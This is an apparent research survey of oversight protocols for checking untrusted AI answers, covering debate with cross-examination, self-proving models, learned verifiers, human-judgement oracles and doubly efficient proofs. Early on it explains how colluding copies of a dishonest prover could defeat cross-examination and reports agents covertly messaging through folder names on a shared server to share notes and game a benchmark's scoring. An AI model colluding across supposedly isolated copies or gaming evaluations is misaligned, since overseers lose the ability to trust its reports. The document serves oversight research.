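Cross-examination fails if the separate copies of A can detect which step V is checking. In the squaring example, a copy asked for the number between 1 and 57 can return 2, which fits the number before it, or 16, which fits the number after it. One bit of information, identifying which of the two steps V is checking, is enough for the copy to choose the answer that will pass. Partial isolation may therefore give no protection.

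The copies can, however, safely share a plan made in advance. Copies of the same model have the same weights, so they could all settle on the same false transcript without communicating, but any false transcript fixed in advance contains an error for B to find. The overseer only has to stop the copies from passing each other information about the current questions.

Isolation between AI agents can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, and each was supposed to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board. The agents all had access to the same internal server for installing software, and they discovered that they could leave messages there in the names of folders.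 More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message, and over 70,000 messages and files were sent in about five days.

Agents given the same task sought each other out and shared notes, as copies of a debater under cross-examination would have to do to help each other. Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk because the results would help the others. Copies of a debater might therefore help each other even if each were rewarded only for its own performance.

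These agents were not debaters, though, and their situation was unusually favourable to collusion. They had tools and a shared server, many ran for days, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They also shared an interest in fooling the benchmark's scoring system. A copy under cross-examination needs no tools or network to answer its one short question, so an overseer can close off far more channels. METR did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, and one researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases. The incident is good evidence that a developer can wrongly believe its agents are isolated. It does not show how often isolation would fail in a debate, or whether AIs rewarded for opposing each other would collude.

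A single-prover proof would remove this worry, since it assumes that the prover remembers the whole conversation. Two other methods also avoid the need for isolation, and neither depends on the open question. If an honest B is available, the overseer can return to the halving protocol, which works whenever the computation fits in near-linear memory. Cryptographic hashes can also commit A to one transcript, but this requires a hardness assumption.

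Isolation is worth some effort to protect because it can replace the honest opponent. Computer scientists found in the early 1990s that a prover can write out the record of a computation in a redundant form called a probabilistically checkable proof. If the claimed answer is false, a check of a few randomly chosen places will probably find an error, whatever the prover writes. For every question in P, a polynomial-time prover can write such a proof, and a near-linear-time verifier can check it. V could ask isolated copies of A for the entries at those places, and would not need B. The soundness would be statistical, and even two colluding models could not defeat it as long as the copies that answer stay isolated.

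An overseer can thus check a computation with an honest opponent, even if the two AIs can communicate, as long as the computation's memory is near-linear. It can also do so without an honest opponent if the AIs are isolated from each other. The overseer needs single-prover proofs when it has neither an honest opponent nor isolation and won't rely on cryptography. This is a narrower loss than the failure of debate as a whole, but still a serious one, because a single capable and untrustworthy AI could break both conditions at once if its copies ran on both sides of the debate and found a way to communicate.

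### Models that prove their own answers

Even if a task has a proof system with one prover, an AI model still has to learn to act as the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) study how to train such "self-proving" models. A self-proving model gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier, written by people, that the answer is right.

The verifier is statistically sound, so no prover, even one that has read its code, can get a wrong answer accepted with probability greater than some bound s. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β, averaged over a given distribution of inputs. Such a model must be right at least β − s of the time on that distribution, but this doesn't guarantee that it is right on any particular input.

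A model that scores 90% on a test may still be wrong about a user's question, and the score does not help the user tell. But when a sound verifier accepts an answer, the user has a reason to trust that particular answer. If the verifier rejects it, the user can ask again or find a better model.

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. One, Transcript Learning, trains a model on recorded conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. The model learns to predict the prover's answer and later messages token by token, given the verifier's questions. Training increases the probability that the model reproduces an entire recorded conversation. Because the verifier accepted every recorded conversation, this probability is a lower bound on the model's chance of convincing the verifier.

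This method needs a supply of successful conversations. With a doubly efficient proof, a developer can generate them by running the honest prover. Without such a prover, a developer can sometimes work backwards. Suppose the task is to produce a large prime p together with the factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is generally hard, but a developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and keep the result if it is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on examples built this way may learn patterns specific to the construction instead of the general skill.

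Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback needs no recorded conversations, because the verifier is a program that the developer can run during training. The model answers a question and then responds to the verifier's questions. Training makes those responses more likely if the verifier accepts, and changes nothing otherwise. If the verifier almost never accepted, the model would learn almost nothing, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with Transcript Learning and then switching to this method.

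They tested both methods on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. The proof is two more integers. For 36 and 84, the answer is 12, and a proof is the pair −2 and 1, because −2 × 36 + 1 × 84 = 12. The verifier checks that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 36 and 84 also divides the left side of the equation, and therefore divides 12, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. A false answer has no valid proof, so here the verifier never accepts one.

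The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, and the inputs were pairs of numbers up to 10,000. On 1,000 pairs that were not in the training data, the results were:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

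With plain Transcript Learning, the model gave the right answer but no valid proof for well over a third of the pairs. An overseer who accepts only proved answers would lose all of these correct answers. Verifier feedback helped but was slow, taking four million rounds of training compared with 100,000 for the other methods. The model did far better when it was shown some of the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way of finding both the divisor and the proof. It also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed, so it had not merely learned to copy those steps.

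The experiment tested whether a model can learn to prove its answers. It was not a realistic case of oversight, since any computer can immediately find the greatest common divisor of two four-digit numbers. It is also old for this field. Amit and colleagues say that other researchers have since applied verifier feedback to full-scale language models, calling it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and that it has spread to areas such as medical reasoning and robotics. Much of this work rewards a model for matching a stored answer or passing a set of tests. That can make the model more capable, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answer to a new question is correct.

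Training against program verifiers is closer to the original idea. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model writes a program along with notes that help prove it correct, and an automatic tool checks that the program meets a formal specification. The specification stays fixed during training, so the model can't pass by replacing the problem with an easier one. A separate audit of the submitted program can also overrule the tool, which matters because a program can meet a flawed specification and still be wrong.

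Self-proving models need a suitable proof system to exist already, as Chen and colleagues point out. Amit and colleagues allow the verifier any polynomial running time, but an overseer needs a near-linear verifier, and the hypothesis directly limits self-proving models under that requirement. Better training cannot create a sound near-linear verifier for a question that has none. A self-proving model has a better chance when such a verifier exists but the honest prover is too slow, because the hypothesis concerns provers that succeed on every input, and the model only has to succeed on most of the inputs it meets.

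### Learned verifiers

In a prover-verifier game, both the prover and the verifier are trained models. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) trains the prover to convince the verifier of a particular answer, whether or not it is true, and trains the verifier to decide correctly. The hope is that the two will develop a protocol that makes the verifier more reliable than it would be alone, even if the protocol is not mathematically sound. Good equilibria exist if the verifier commits to its strategy first or if both choose at once, but the game has bad solutions if the prover commits first.

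*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes these games as mainly a way to train a model to produce output that a weaker verifier can check more easily. With self-proving models, by contrast, a fixed verifier checks each answer when someone uses the model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) presents learned verifiers as an advantage, since most earlier work needed people to design the verifier and the proof system by hand. Learned verifiers could help with tasks that nobody knows how to formalise, but they come with no proof that a clever prover can't fool them. UK AISI's list of open problems includes what guarantees such games could have, and on which tasks.

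If the hypothesis is true, no amount of training could turn such a game into a doubly efficient interactive proof for the exceptional question. The game would lose a possible best outcome, but no guarantee that it has now. The schemes covered so far depend on the open question to different degrees:

- Directly: single-prover proofs with statistical soundness, and self-proving models that use them with a near-linear verifier. They can cover all of P only if the hypothesis is false.
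- As insurance: the halving protocol, debate with cross-examination, Kol and Raz's competing provers, refereed delegation, and probabilistically checkable proofs read through isolated copies. Their guarantees hold either way, as long as their own assumptions do. The open question decides whether a cheap single-prover proof could always take over if the opponent turns out to be dishonest or the isolation fails.
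- Not at all: cryptographic arguments with a single prover, which rest on a hardness assumption instead, and learned prover-verifier games, which have no general guarantee to lose.

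## Would a proof system for every efficient computation cover human judgement?

A proof system for every question in P would not cover human judgement, because it would only confirm what a fully specified program outputs. An overseer's questions often depend on things that nobody has written down as a program, such as whether a contract is fair or whether a scientific study has a serious flaw. When a computation can consult people about these things, single-prover protocols face a limit that holds whether or not every question in P has a proof system. Debate avoids this limit, but single-prover protocols can do so only by assuming more about the task or the source of the answers.

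### Human judgement as an oracle

The debate theorems model human judgement as an oracle, a function O that takes a question of l bits and returns yes or no. The provers and the verifier can query O, but they can't see how it produces its answers. O can also model a laboratory test or a web search.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a training setup in which the model predicts what a person would say when a debater queries O, and a real person answers when V queries O. The number of queries V makes therefore measures how much human labour a protocol needs, while the debaters can make trillions of queries without taking up anyone's time. After training, the models still debate but no person takes part, and the overseer trusts A's output unless B points out a flaw.

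An overseer could replace the oracle with a model trained to imitate the human judges, as AI companies do with reward models. The model is a known program, so a positive answer to the open question would cover any efficient computation that uses it. But the proof would confirm only the result based on the model's judgements, so if the model is wrong about a clause, the proof will confirm the wrong result.

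### Why the algebra breaks

The known general proofs for ordinary programs extend a computation from bits to larger numbers. In the last step of the sum-check protocol for the foursome example, V evaluates the polynomial P at a random point, where each of the 40 variables is a number up to about 2^61 instead of 0 or 1. V can do this because every logical operation has an algebraic version. "x and y" becomes x·y, "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These formulas give the usual results for 0 and 1 but also work for every other number. The table of who knows whom can be extended similarly, provided that V reads all of it.

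Suppose a human judge replaces the table and decides which pairs of people would work well together. Ten bits identify a person, so the judge can answer a question about person 0000000101. In the last step, though, V would need an answer about a "person" whose first bit is 1,482,907,336. No such person exists, so the judge can't answer. V could calculate the missing value from the judge's answers to every possible question, but if questions are 1,000 bits long, there are 2^1000 of them. The prover could supply the value instead, but V couldn't check it.

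A theorem relativises if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle. Some of the best-known theorems about interactive proofs do not relativise. With no oracle, a polynomial-time verifier and a single prover can settle every question in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, recall a 1994 proof that IP and PSPACE differ, with probability 1, when everyone has access to a random oracle, which answers each new question by tossing coins and always repeats that answer if asked again.

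The matching theorem about debate does relativise. In that theorem, two debaters take turns choosing bits, and V then evaluates one formula on those bits. If the formula contains questions to O, V can ask them, because they are ordinary strings of zeros and ones.

In 2025, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute based a rule of thumb on this difference. According to Chen and colleagues, the rule is that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team has no exact definition of a result that fails to relativise, and it accepts that someone may find an application that breaks the rule. The rule is meant for settings where something like a person does the checking, so it does not apply to self-proving models, whose verifier is a program. The team also says that relativising is not enough, because an oracle captures the limits of human intuition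 but not the machine's limits, which cause the obfuscated arguments problem.

### A computation that depends on every answer

Barbara and colleagues prove that better algebra would not solve the problem. For essentially any number of steps t, they construct a computation that makes t queries to a random oracle and show that no single-prover protocol can check it unless the number of queries V makes grows as fast as t. This holds even if the protocol has many rounds and V takes far more than t steps on other work. It also holds for protocols that are only computationally sound.

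The computation divides its t questions into groups and works out whether the number of yes answers in each group is odd or even. The claim to be checked is the list of these results. Changing any one answer changes one of the results, so the claim depends on every answer.

Suppose that t is a million and that the claim is true. V talks to the honest prover, asks the oracle 10,000 of the million questions, and accepts. Now suppose we flip the oracle's answer to one of the million questions, chosen at random, which makes the claim false. A cheating prover can run the honest prover's program with the old answer to that question, and so send V exactly the messages that the honest prover would have sent before the flip. V can detect the change only if it asks the flipped question, which has a chance of at most 1 in 100. V therefore accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one.

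This cheating prover needs little more time than the honest one and doesn't have to break any cryptography, so a hardness assumption can't protect the verifier here the way it can for ordinary computations.

The theorem is about random oracles, whose answer to one question reveals nothing about their answer to the next. Human judgement is more regular. For example, someone who finds a clause unfair will probably object to a close paraphrase of it too. The theorem therefore does not settle whether some single-prover protocol could exploit these regularities, though it does rule out a protocol that works for every computation with every oracle.

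### Debate with judges who disagree

In the example with a million questions, an honest B can name the question whose answer A has changed. V asks the oracle that one question and catches the lie. Debate with cross-examination can do this for any deterministic oracle, so a second prover provably helps when the computation uses one. Nobody has shown that a second prover helps with ordinary computations.

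But people do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also study a stochastic oracle, which answers yes to each question with some fixed probability. This lets A cheat in a new way, by misstating each probability by about 1/T, where T is the number of steps. V would need a very large sample to detect such a small error at any one step, but T of these errors can add up to a different result.

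To prevent this, the theorem requires a computation that is not too sensitive to small changes in the judges. A program M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′, replacing O with O′ changes M's probability of answering yes by less than

K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question),

whatever M's input. The difference on a question is the gap between the two oracles' probabilities of answering yes. If K is 5 and O′ is always within one percentage point of O, then M's probability of answering yes changes by less than five percentage points. For a program with T steps, K is never more than about T.

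An opinion poll shows how much K can vary. Suppose M polls T people on one question and reports the majority answer. If 90% of people would say yes, another oracle must differ from this one by about 40 percentage points to change the majority, so K is about 2.5 whatever T is. But if opinion is so evenly split that the poll finds the true majority only two times in three, K is about 0.8√T, or 800 for a million people.

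The protocol goes through M's transcript one bit at a time:

1. A states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. A and B toss a shared coin. Each asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and drop the whole part. The result is random as long as one side is honest. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than the probability A stated, and 0 otherwise.
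3. If B finds that A has misstated the probability, B stops the debate. V then draws many samples for that one bit, which means asking people if the bit is a human judgement. V rejects A's claim if the samples are too far from A's figure, and otherwise accepts it.
4. If B never stops the debate, V goes by the last bit.

Without the shared coin, A could state honest probabilities and then choose whichever bits suited it.

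Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's instructions include leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Suppose that A excludes a study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would see such a flaw in it. If B objects, human raters look at only that study. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

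In Theorem 6.2, for a K-Lipschitz program with T steps and questions of length l, the provers take O(K²T log T) time, while the verifier V takes O(K² + l log T) time and makes O(K²) queries. V accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens this gap. A version of the proof was also checked in Lean, a proof-checking language.

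The K² comes from V's sampling. V has to detect an error of about 1/K in a stated probability, and telling apart two coins whose chances of heads differ by 1/K takes about K² tosses. V could run M itself in about T steps, so the debate saves work only if K² is far below T, that is, if K is well below √T. The evenly split poll is at this limit, and no small sample could have settled it anyway. The lopsided poll needs only a constant number of queries.

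That constant is very large in the published protocol. Even for K = 1, V draws about 20 million samples, so for a task with a million judgements, it would take less work to ask people for every judgement. Careful tuning could probably reduce the number of samples greatly, but it would still grow with K².

### Single-prover protocols for robust tasks

Chen and colleagues keep the single prover and exclude computations in which everything depends on one answer. They describe a task as a circuit with n input bits, depth D and ℓ gates that each query the oracle. The circuit is ε-robust if, on every input, changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers leaves the output the same.

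The definition is stricter when some questions depend on earlier answers. If someone changes an early answer, the circuit recomputes its later questions from it, and the oracle answers those truthfully. Only the deliberate change counts towards the limit. A robust circuit must therefore reach the same output even though one changed answer can alter many of the later questions.

Robustness makes spot checks useful. If the prover writes every question and answer in a fixed list, and more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, V will probably find an error by checking somewhat more than 1/ε random entries. If fewer are wrong, the errors don't affect the output. V still needs to know that the questions are the right ones, that the output follows from the list, and that the prover can't change the list during the checks.

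When no question depends on an earlier answer, Chen and colleagues use an interactive proof of proximity, in which V reads only a few entries of a long text and rejects if the text is far from every text that would make the claim true. Here the text is the true list of questions and answers. If the circuit's real output is no, robustness guarantees that this list is far from every list that leads to yes. V asks the prover for about 1/ε entries of the true list, then checks the answers by consulting people and the questions with an ordinary doubly efficient proof for shallow circuits. Such a proof works for the questions because they depend only on the input, so computing them does not involve the oracle.

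If later questions depend on earlier answers, the ordinary proof no longer applies. A second proof of proximity, run to check that dependence, would show only that the later questions follow from some list of answers close to the true one, and there may be many such lists. The prover could wait to see which entries V asks for and then pick a list that fits, as A did in the squaring example when it switched between 2 and 16.

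The remedy is for the prover to send a short checksum of each level of questions and answers before V asks anything. A level contains questions that depend only on earlier levels. The checksums come from an error-correcting code, which ensures that no two different lists close to the correct one have the same checksum, so the prover has to stick to one list per level. A cryptographic hash would need only a few hundred bits, but the checksum works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Its length has to grow with the number of errors it allows for, which is εℓ.

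The third protocol does use hashes, and it has only computational soundness. The prover hashes the whole list and uses Kilian's method to give a cryptographic argument that it knows a list with this hash on which the circuit outputs yes. V then picks random entries, and the prover reveals them with evidence that they match the hash. V asks people whether the answers are right. The hash fixes every level at once, so the work required does not depend on how many levels there are.

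The fourth protocol replaces the robustness assumption with a condition on the oracle, which must be a low-degree polynomial that can also be evaluated at points other than zeros and ones. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. V picks a random point, gets both values there, and queries the oracle once to check whether the second value is the right answer to the first. If any answer is wrong, the answer polynomial differs from the correct one almost everywhere, so V will almost certainly detect the error.

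This does not contradict the impossibility result. The proof of that result relies on two oracles that differ in only a few answers, whereas two different low-degree polynomials differ at nearly every point.

A person can't act as this oracle, for the same reason that sum-check fails with a human judge, but a database can, since any table of N entries extends to a polynomial of this kind. However, evaluating that polynomial at a new random point generally means reading all N entries, and V has to trust whoever does it. This may be practical for a company's own records, but for the web someone would have to keep a trusted copy and read all of it for each check. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

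### A million judgements

The table gives V's time and queries for all four protocols, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors, the length of a question and the size of the cryptographic keys. Here d is the number of levels. V accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ in the first two protocols and at most 1/2 in the third. The last column is for a task with ℓ = 10^6 judgements and ε = 0.01. It uses σ = 1 in the first two rows and d = 10 in the second.

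| Theorem | Soundness | Condition | Verifier time | Queries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | statistical | ε-robust, one level | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | about 100 |
| 4.5 | statistical | ε-robust, d levels | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | about 1,000 |
| 4.10 | computational | ε-robust, any number of levels | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | 200 |
| 5.4 | computational | low-degree oracle | n | 1 | 1 |

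The third protocol's 200 is exact, because V checks 2/ε entries. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, 200 random checks all miss them with probability at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. To bring this below one in a million, V needs about 1,400 checks, which is still 700 times fewer than the million judgements. The first protocol needs σ = 20 for similar confidence, so it takes about 2,000 queries, multiplied by the factors the table omits.

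V's machine time can be much larger than its number of queries. With D = 100, the term εℓD comes to a million steps. A computer can run those almost instantly, while a million human judgements could take years, so for most tasks the number of queries matters more. V can also reduce its machine time by making more queries, because a task that tolerates 1% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the first protocol use ten times as many queries but reduces εℓD to 100,000 steps.

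If ε stays fixed while the task grows, V's time in the two statistically sound protocols grows with ℓ times D, so it is near-linear in n only for suitable combinations of ℓ, D and n. In the second protocol, the number of queries also grows with d. Once d reaches εℓ, which is 10,000 levels in the example, V asks as many questions as the task requires. An AI agent that needs a fresh judgement at every step of a long project would be past that point. A positive answer to the open question would let V check the first level of questions efficiently at any depth, but the proofs of proximity would need a separate improvement.

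### When one clause decides the outcome

The contract example, which Chen and colleagues borrow from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, fits the robustness assumption poorly. Suppose a contract has a million passages and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one. If only one passage is bad, a dishonest prover can hide it by changing one answer in a million, and 200 random checks would find that answer about once in 5,000 attempts.

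Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This kind of redundancy protects against honest mistakes but not against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose that 11 people judge each passage. To hide one bad passage, the prover must change 6 of the 11 million answers, an even smaller fraction than one in a million. For the contract to be robust at ε = 0.01, every passage that could decide the outcome on its own would need about 2% of all the questions, so there could be at most 50 such passages.

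Broader questions would work better. If each question were whether a random half of the contract contains a bad passage, one bad passage would affect about half the answers, and the prover would have to change a large share of them. But someone would have to read half a million passages to answer each question.

Asking several people does help in a debate. Suppose nine people in ten would judge any given passage correctly, and M takes the majority view of 1,000 people on each passage. Another oracle would have to differ from this one by more than 30 percentage points to be likely to change the overall result, so K is only about 3. The provers have to simulate a billion judgements, but V samples people's views on only one passage. If B is honest, debate can handle the contract, unlike the robust protocols.

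Robustness suits tasks that combine many small pieces of evidence, such as a large survey or a review of many studies. But the definition must hold for every possible input, so a majority vote qualifies only if none comes within about one percentage point of a tie. Nobody has measured how many realistic tasks meet this condition. Chen and colleagues list this as a question for experiments, and they also leave open how to model redundancy formally.

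### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives another way around the impossibility result, one that requires neither an honest opponent nor a robust task. The oracle digitally signs each answer together with its question, so anyone with the public key can check the signature without asking the question again. The prover collects signed answers to all of its questions, then gives a cryptographic argument that it holds a complete signed record on which the program outputs yes. V needs only the public key from the oracle.

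This works even for the computation that depends on every answer. The cheating prover in that proof had to pretend the oracle had given a different answer, which would now require forging a signature. The protocol is only computationally sound, and V has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret.

Chiesa and colleagues designed the protocol mainly to protect confidential data such as medical records. It also keeps V's own work small, but it does not reduce human labour. In the other protocols, the prover can predict what people would say, and V asks real people about only a few cases. Here the prover needs a real answer to every question, because a prediction carries no signature. Collecting a million signed answers may be practical when the signer is a laboratory instrument or a database, but a lawyer who signs answers about a contract has to read the whole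 contract.

### Tasks that nobody can state

In all of these protocols, the overseer must be able to state the computation that the prover claims to have done. Chen and colleagues leave tasks that nobody can describe this way as an open problem. Those tasks may include much of what people would want from an AI more capable than they are.

However, the description can be quite general. In another version of the caffeine example, the researcher has no plan for the review and asks the model to propose one, justify it step by step and carry it out. The computation to be checked then consists of confirming that each step of the justification is clearly correct and executing the plan. The researcher must be able to judge each step of the justification but does not need to know how to design a review.

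Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a key limitation of their debate protocols is that the models must be able to lay out their reasoning in a form that people could judge correct, given enough time and care. They add that a very powerful AI might carry out efficient computations that people couldn't judge from any transcript of reasonable length. For example, an AI might use a pattern across millions of measurements to predict correctly that a new alloy will resist corrosion, but be unable to break that pattern down into steps a person could assess. The overseer could test the alloy, but could not use these protocols to check the prediction beforehand.

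## How much survives if claims are limited to shallow computations?

An overseer who accepts only claims about shallow computations can check them with doubly efficient interactive proofs, even if some efficient computations have no such proofs. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first presented in 2008) gives the protocol. Its value for oversight depends on how much of what an AI does is shallow, or can be made shallow.

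### One wrong gate

Suppose the prover has lied about a circuit's output. V could ask for the values of the two gates that feed the output, then the four gates that feed those, and so on down to the input, which V knows. But the number of values doubles at every layer, as Jin (2024) points out in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*. If V instead followed one randomly chosen gate of each pair, its chance of finding a single false gate would halve with every layer, much as in the halving protocol without an opponent.

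The protocol avoids both problems by encoding each layer so that one wrong value changes almost the whole encoding. A small circuit with inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5 illustrates this. One gate multiplies the first two inputs to get 6, another multiplies the last two to get 20, and a final gate adds the products to get 26. All arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101.

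Two bits are enough to label the inputs, with 2 at (0,0), 3 at (0,1), 4 at (1,0) and 5 at (1,1). The polynomial f(x, y) = 2 + 2x + y has these values at the four labels and is also defined everywhere else, for example f(3, 4) = 12. A polynomial of this kind is called a low-degree extension of the list. We can build one for any list by multiplying each value by a polynomial that equals 1 at that value's label and 0 at the other labels, then adding the results. For the label (1,1), that polynomial is xy.

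If someone changes the last input from 5 to 6, one of the list's four entries changes, and f changes by xy. Since xy is 0 only when x or y is 0, the old and new polynomials agree at 201 of the 10,201 possible points. A random point therefore exposes the change 98% of the time.

### Catching a false total

The two products also have a low-degree extension, g(z) = 6 + 14z, which is 6 at z = 0 and 20 at z = 1. Suppose the prover claims that the circuit outputs 30 instead of 26.

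1. The output should equal g(0) + g(1), so V asks the prover for g. The true g gives 26, so the prover has to send something else, such as 8 + 14z. V checks that 8 + 22 = 30 and picks a random number, say 10. The prover is now committed to the claim that g(10) is 148, which is 47 modulo 101. The true value is 146, or 45.
2. V doesn't know g(10), but can write it in terms of the inputs. Because g is a straight line, g(10) = 10 × g(1) − 9 × g(0). This is the sum, over u = 0 and u = 1, of h(u) = (19u − 9) × f(u, 0) × f(u, 1). V asks for h as a polynomial in u. The true h adds up to 45, so the prover sends h(u) + 1, which adds up to the 47 it needs. V picks another random number, say 3, and the prover is committed to the claim that h(3) is 23.
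3. V computes h(3) from the inputs: 48 × 8 × 9 = 3,456, which is 22 modulo 101. The claim was 23, so V rejects it.

The prover could have escaped detection by luck. A false line in step 1 can agree with the true one at no more than one of the 101 numbers, and a false polynomial of degree 3 in step 2 can agree with the true one at no more than three. The chance of escaping is therefore at most 4 in 101. With a prime near 2^61 instead of 101, it is less than one in 10^17.

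Steps 1 and 2 are each a sum-check with one variable. In a wide layer, the sum has many variables, and V fixes them one at a time, as in the foursome example.

Step 3 needed f at two points, (3, 0) and (3, 1), which were easy to evaluate because f encodes the inputs. With more layers below, V would have to take both values from the prover, and the number of claims would again double at each layer. The prover could also choose two values that fit its lie, such as 1 and 11 instead of 8 and 9, since 48 × 1 × 11 is 23 modulo 101.

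To merge the two claims into one, V asks the prover for f along the line through both points. The true answer is 8 + t, where t = 0 gives the first point and t = 1 the second. To match its false values, the prover might send 1 + 10t. V then picks a random t, say 4, which commits the prover to the claim that f(3, 4) is 41, when it is 12. The parties now have one false claim about one point and can move down a layer.

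### From the output to the input

For a large circuit, number the layers from 0 at the output to D at the input, and let f_i be the low-degree extension of the values in layer i. If every gate is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, then two neighbouring layers are related by

> f_(i−1)(z) = the sum, over all pairs of gates v and w in layer i, of wire(z, v, w) × (1 − f_i(v) × f_i(w)).

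The factor 1 − ab is the algebraic version of NAND. The wiring polynomial, wire(z, v, w), extends a function that is 1 if gate z takes its inputs from v and w, and 0 otherwise. Sum-check reduces a claim about f_(i−1) at one point to claims about f_i at two points, and the line merges those two claims into one. After D layers, V has a claim about the extension of the input at one random point, which V can check alone.

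Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum prove that any circuit of depth D and size T with a sufficiently regular description has an interactive proof in which the honest prover runs in time polynomial in T. The verifier V runs in time n times a polynomial in D and log T, where n is the input length. Goldreich gives a tighter bound for V of n + D, up to powers of log n. The prover is efficient because it handles the circuit one layer at a time, whereas the slow protocols from around 1990 turned the whole computation into a single algebraic expression.

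The shallow variant of the example has 2^10 layers of 2^30 gates. Each gate's label is 30 bits long, so the sum over pairs has 60 variables and takes 60 rounds per layer, or about 61,000 rounds for all the layers. V does around a dozen additions and multiplications per round, a little under 10^6 steps altogether, plus a few operations for each of the 2^20 input bits. V therefore takes a few million steps instead of a trillion. With a prime near 2^61, a cheating prover succeeds less than once in ten trillion attempts.

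For the sequential version, which has about 2^40 layers, the protocol saves V memory but no time. V only has to store the current claim, which takes a few thousand bits, while the program uses a million.

Between these two cases, the protocol works at greater depths than "shallow" suggests. By Goldreich's bound, V's time stays near-linear as long as the depth is at most about n. For a circuit with 2^40 gates and depth 2^20, V would take around 10^9 steps, a thousand times fewer than evaluating the circuit. If P contains a question with no interactive proof that V can check in near-linear time, then no regular circuit of polynomial size and depth about n can answer that question.

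### A circuit too large to read

V can't read a circuit with 2^40 gates, but it needs the value of the wiring polynomial at one random point per layer, so the circuit must have a regular description. Specifically, the circuit must be log-space uniform, which means a program can list its gates and connections using memory proportional to the logarithm of the circuit's size. Standard conversions of programs into circuits satisfy this condition because they repeat the same small pattern of gates at every step.

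Even with such a description, computing the wiring polynomial could take V almost as long as evaluating the circuit. In the original protocol, the prover supplies the polynomial's values and proves them correct in a second run of the protocol. The second run checks a computation that uses very little memory, and the circuit for that computation is regular enough for V to handle unaided. Goldreich's version avoids the second run by applying the protocol to a universal circuit, which first builds the circuit in question and then evaluates it. This makes the circuit deeper by a power of log n, but V can evaluate its wiring pattern quickly.

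A shallow circuit found through a long search may have no such pattern. V can then process the circuit before the input arrives and keep a short summary, but this preparation takes at least as long as evaluating the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that V can use each summary only once, because a second use would let the prover predict V's random numbers.

### How deep is an AI's reasoning?

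One pass through a neural network is shallow. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the depth of Gemma 3, a family of Google language models. It counts an addition, a multiplication or a simple function of one number as one level, and a sum of k numbers as log k levels. At the maximum text length, the model with 1 billion parameters has a depth of at most 4,490, and the one with 27 billion has a depth of at most 11,662. Doubling the text length adds only 20 levels to the bound for the largest model.

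Other models are similar. Among open-source models that reason in text, Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* finds none with a depth above 17,000, and it finds that depth has grown little in recent years. In its estimates, a layer of a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, counts as about 80 levels.

Many useful claims rest on separate model passes that can run in parallel. Suppose a fixed, known model replaces the lawyer in the contract example and judges each of the million passages in its own pass. Combining the million verdicts adds 20 levels to the depth of one pass, so a single-prover proof can cover the contract. This holds even when one bad passage decides the outcome, a case the spot checks for robust tasks could not handle.

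A chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem, is a much deeper computation because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. If the largest Gemma 3 model writes 10,000 tokens, the depth can reach 10^8. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that this added depth is why writing helps. Without a chain of thought, a transformer of constant depth can solve only problems that have circuits of constant depth.

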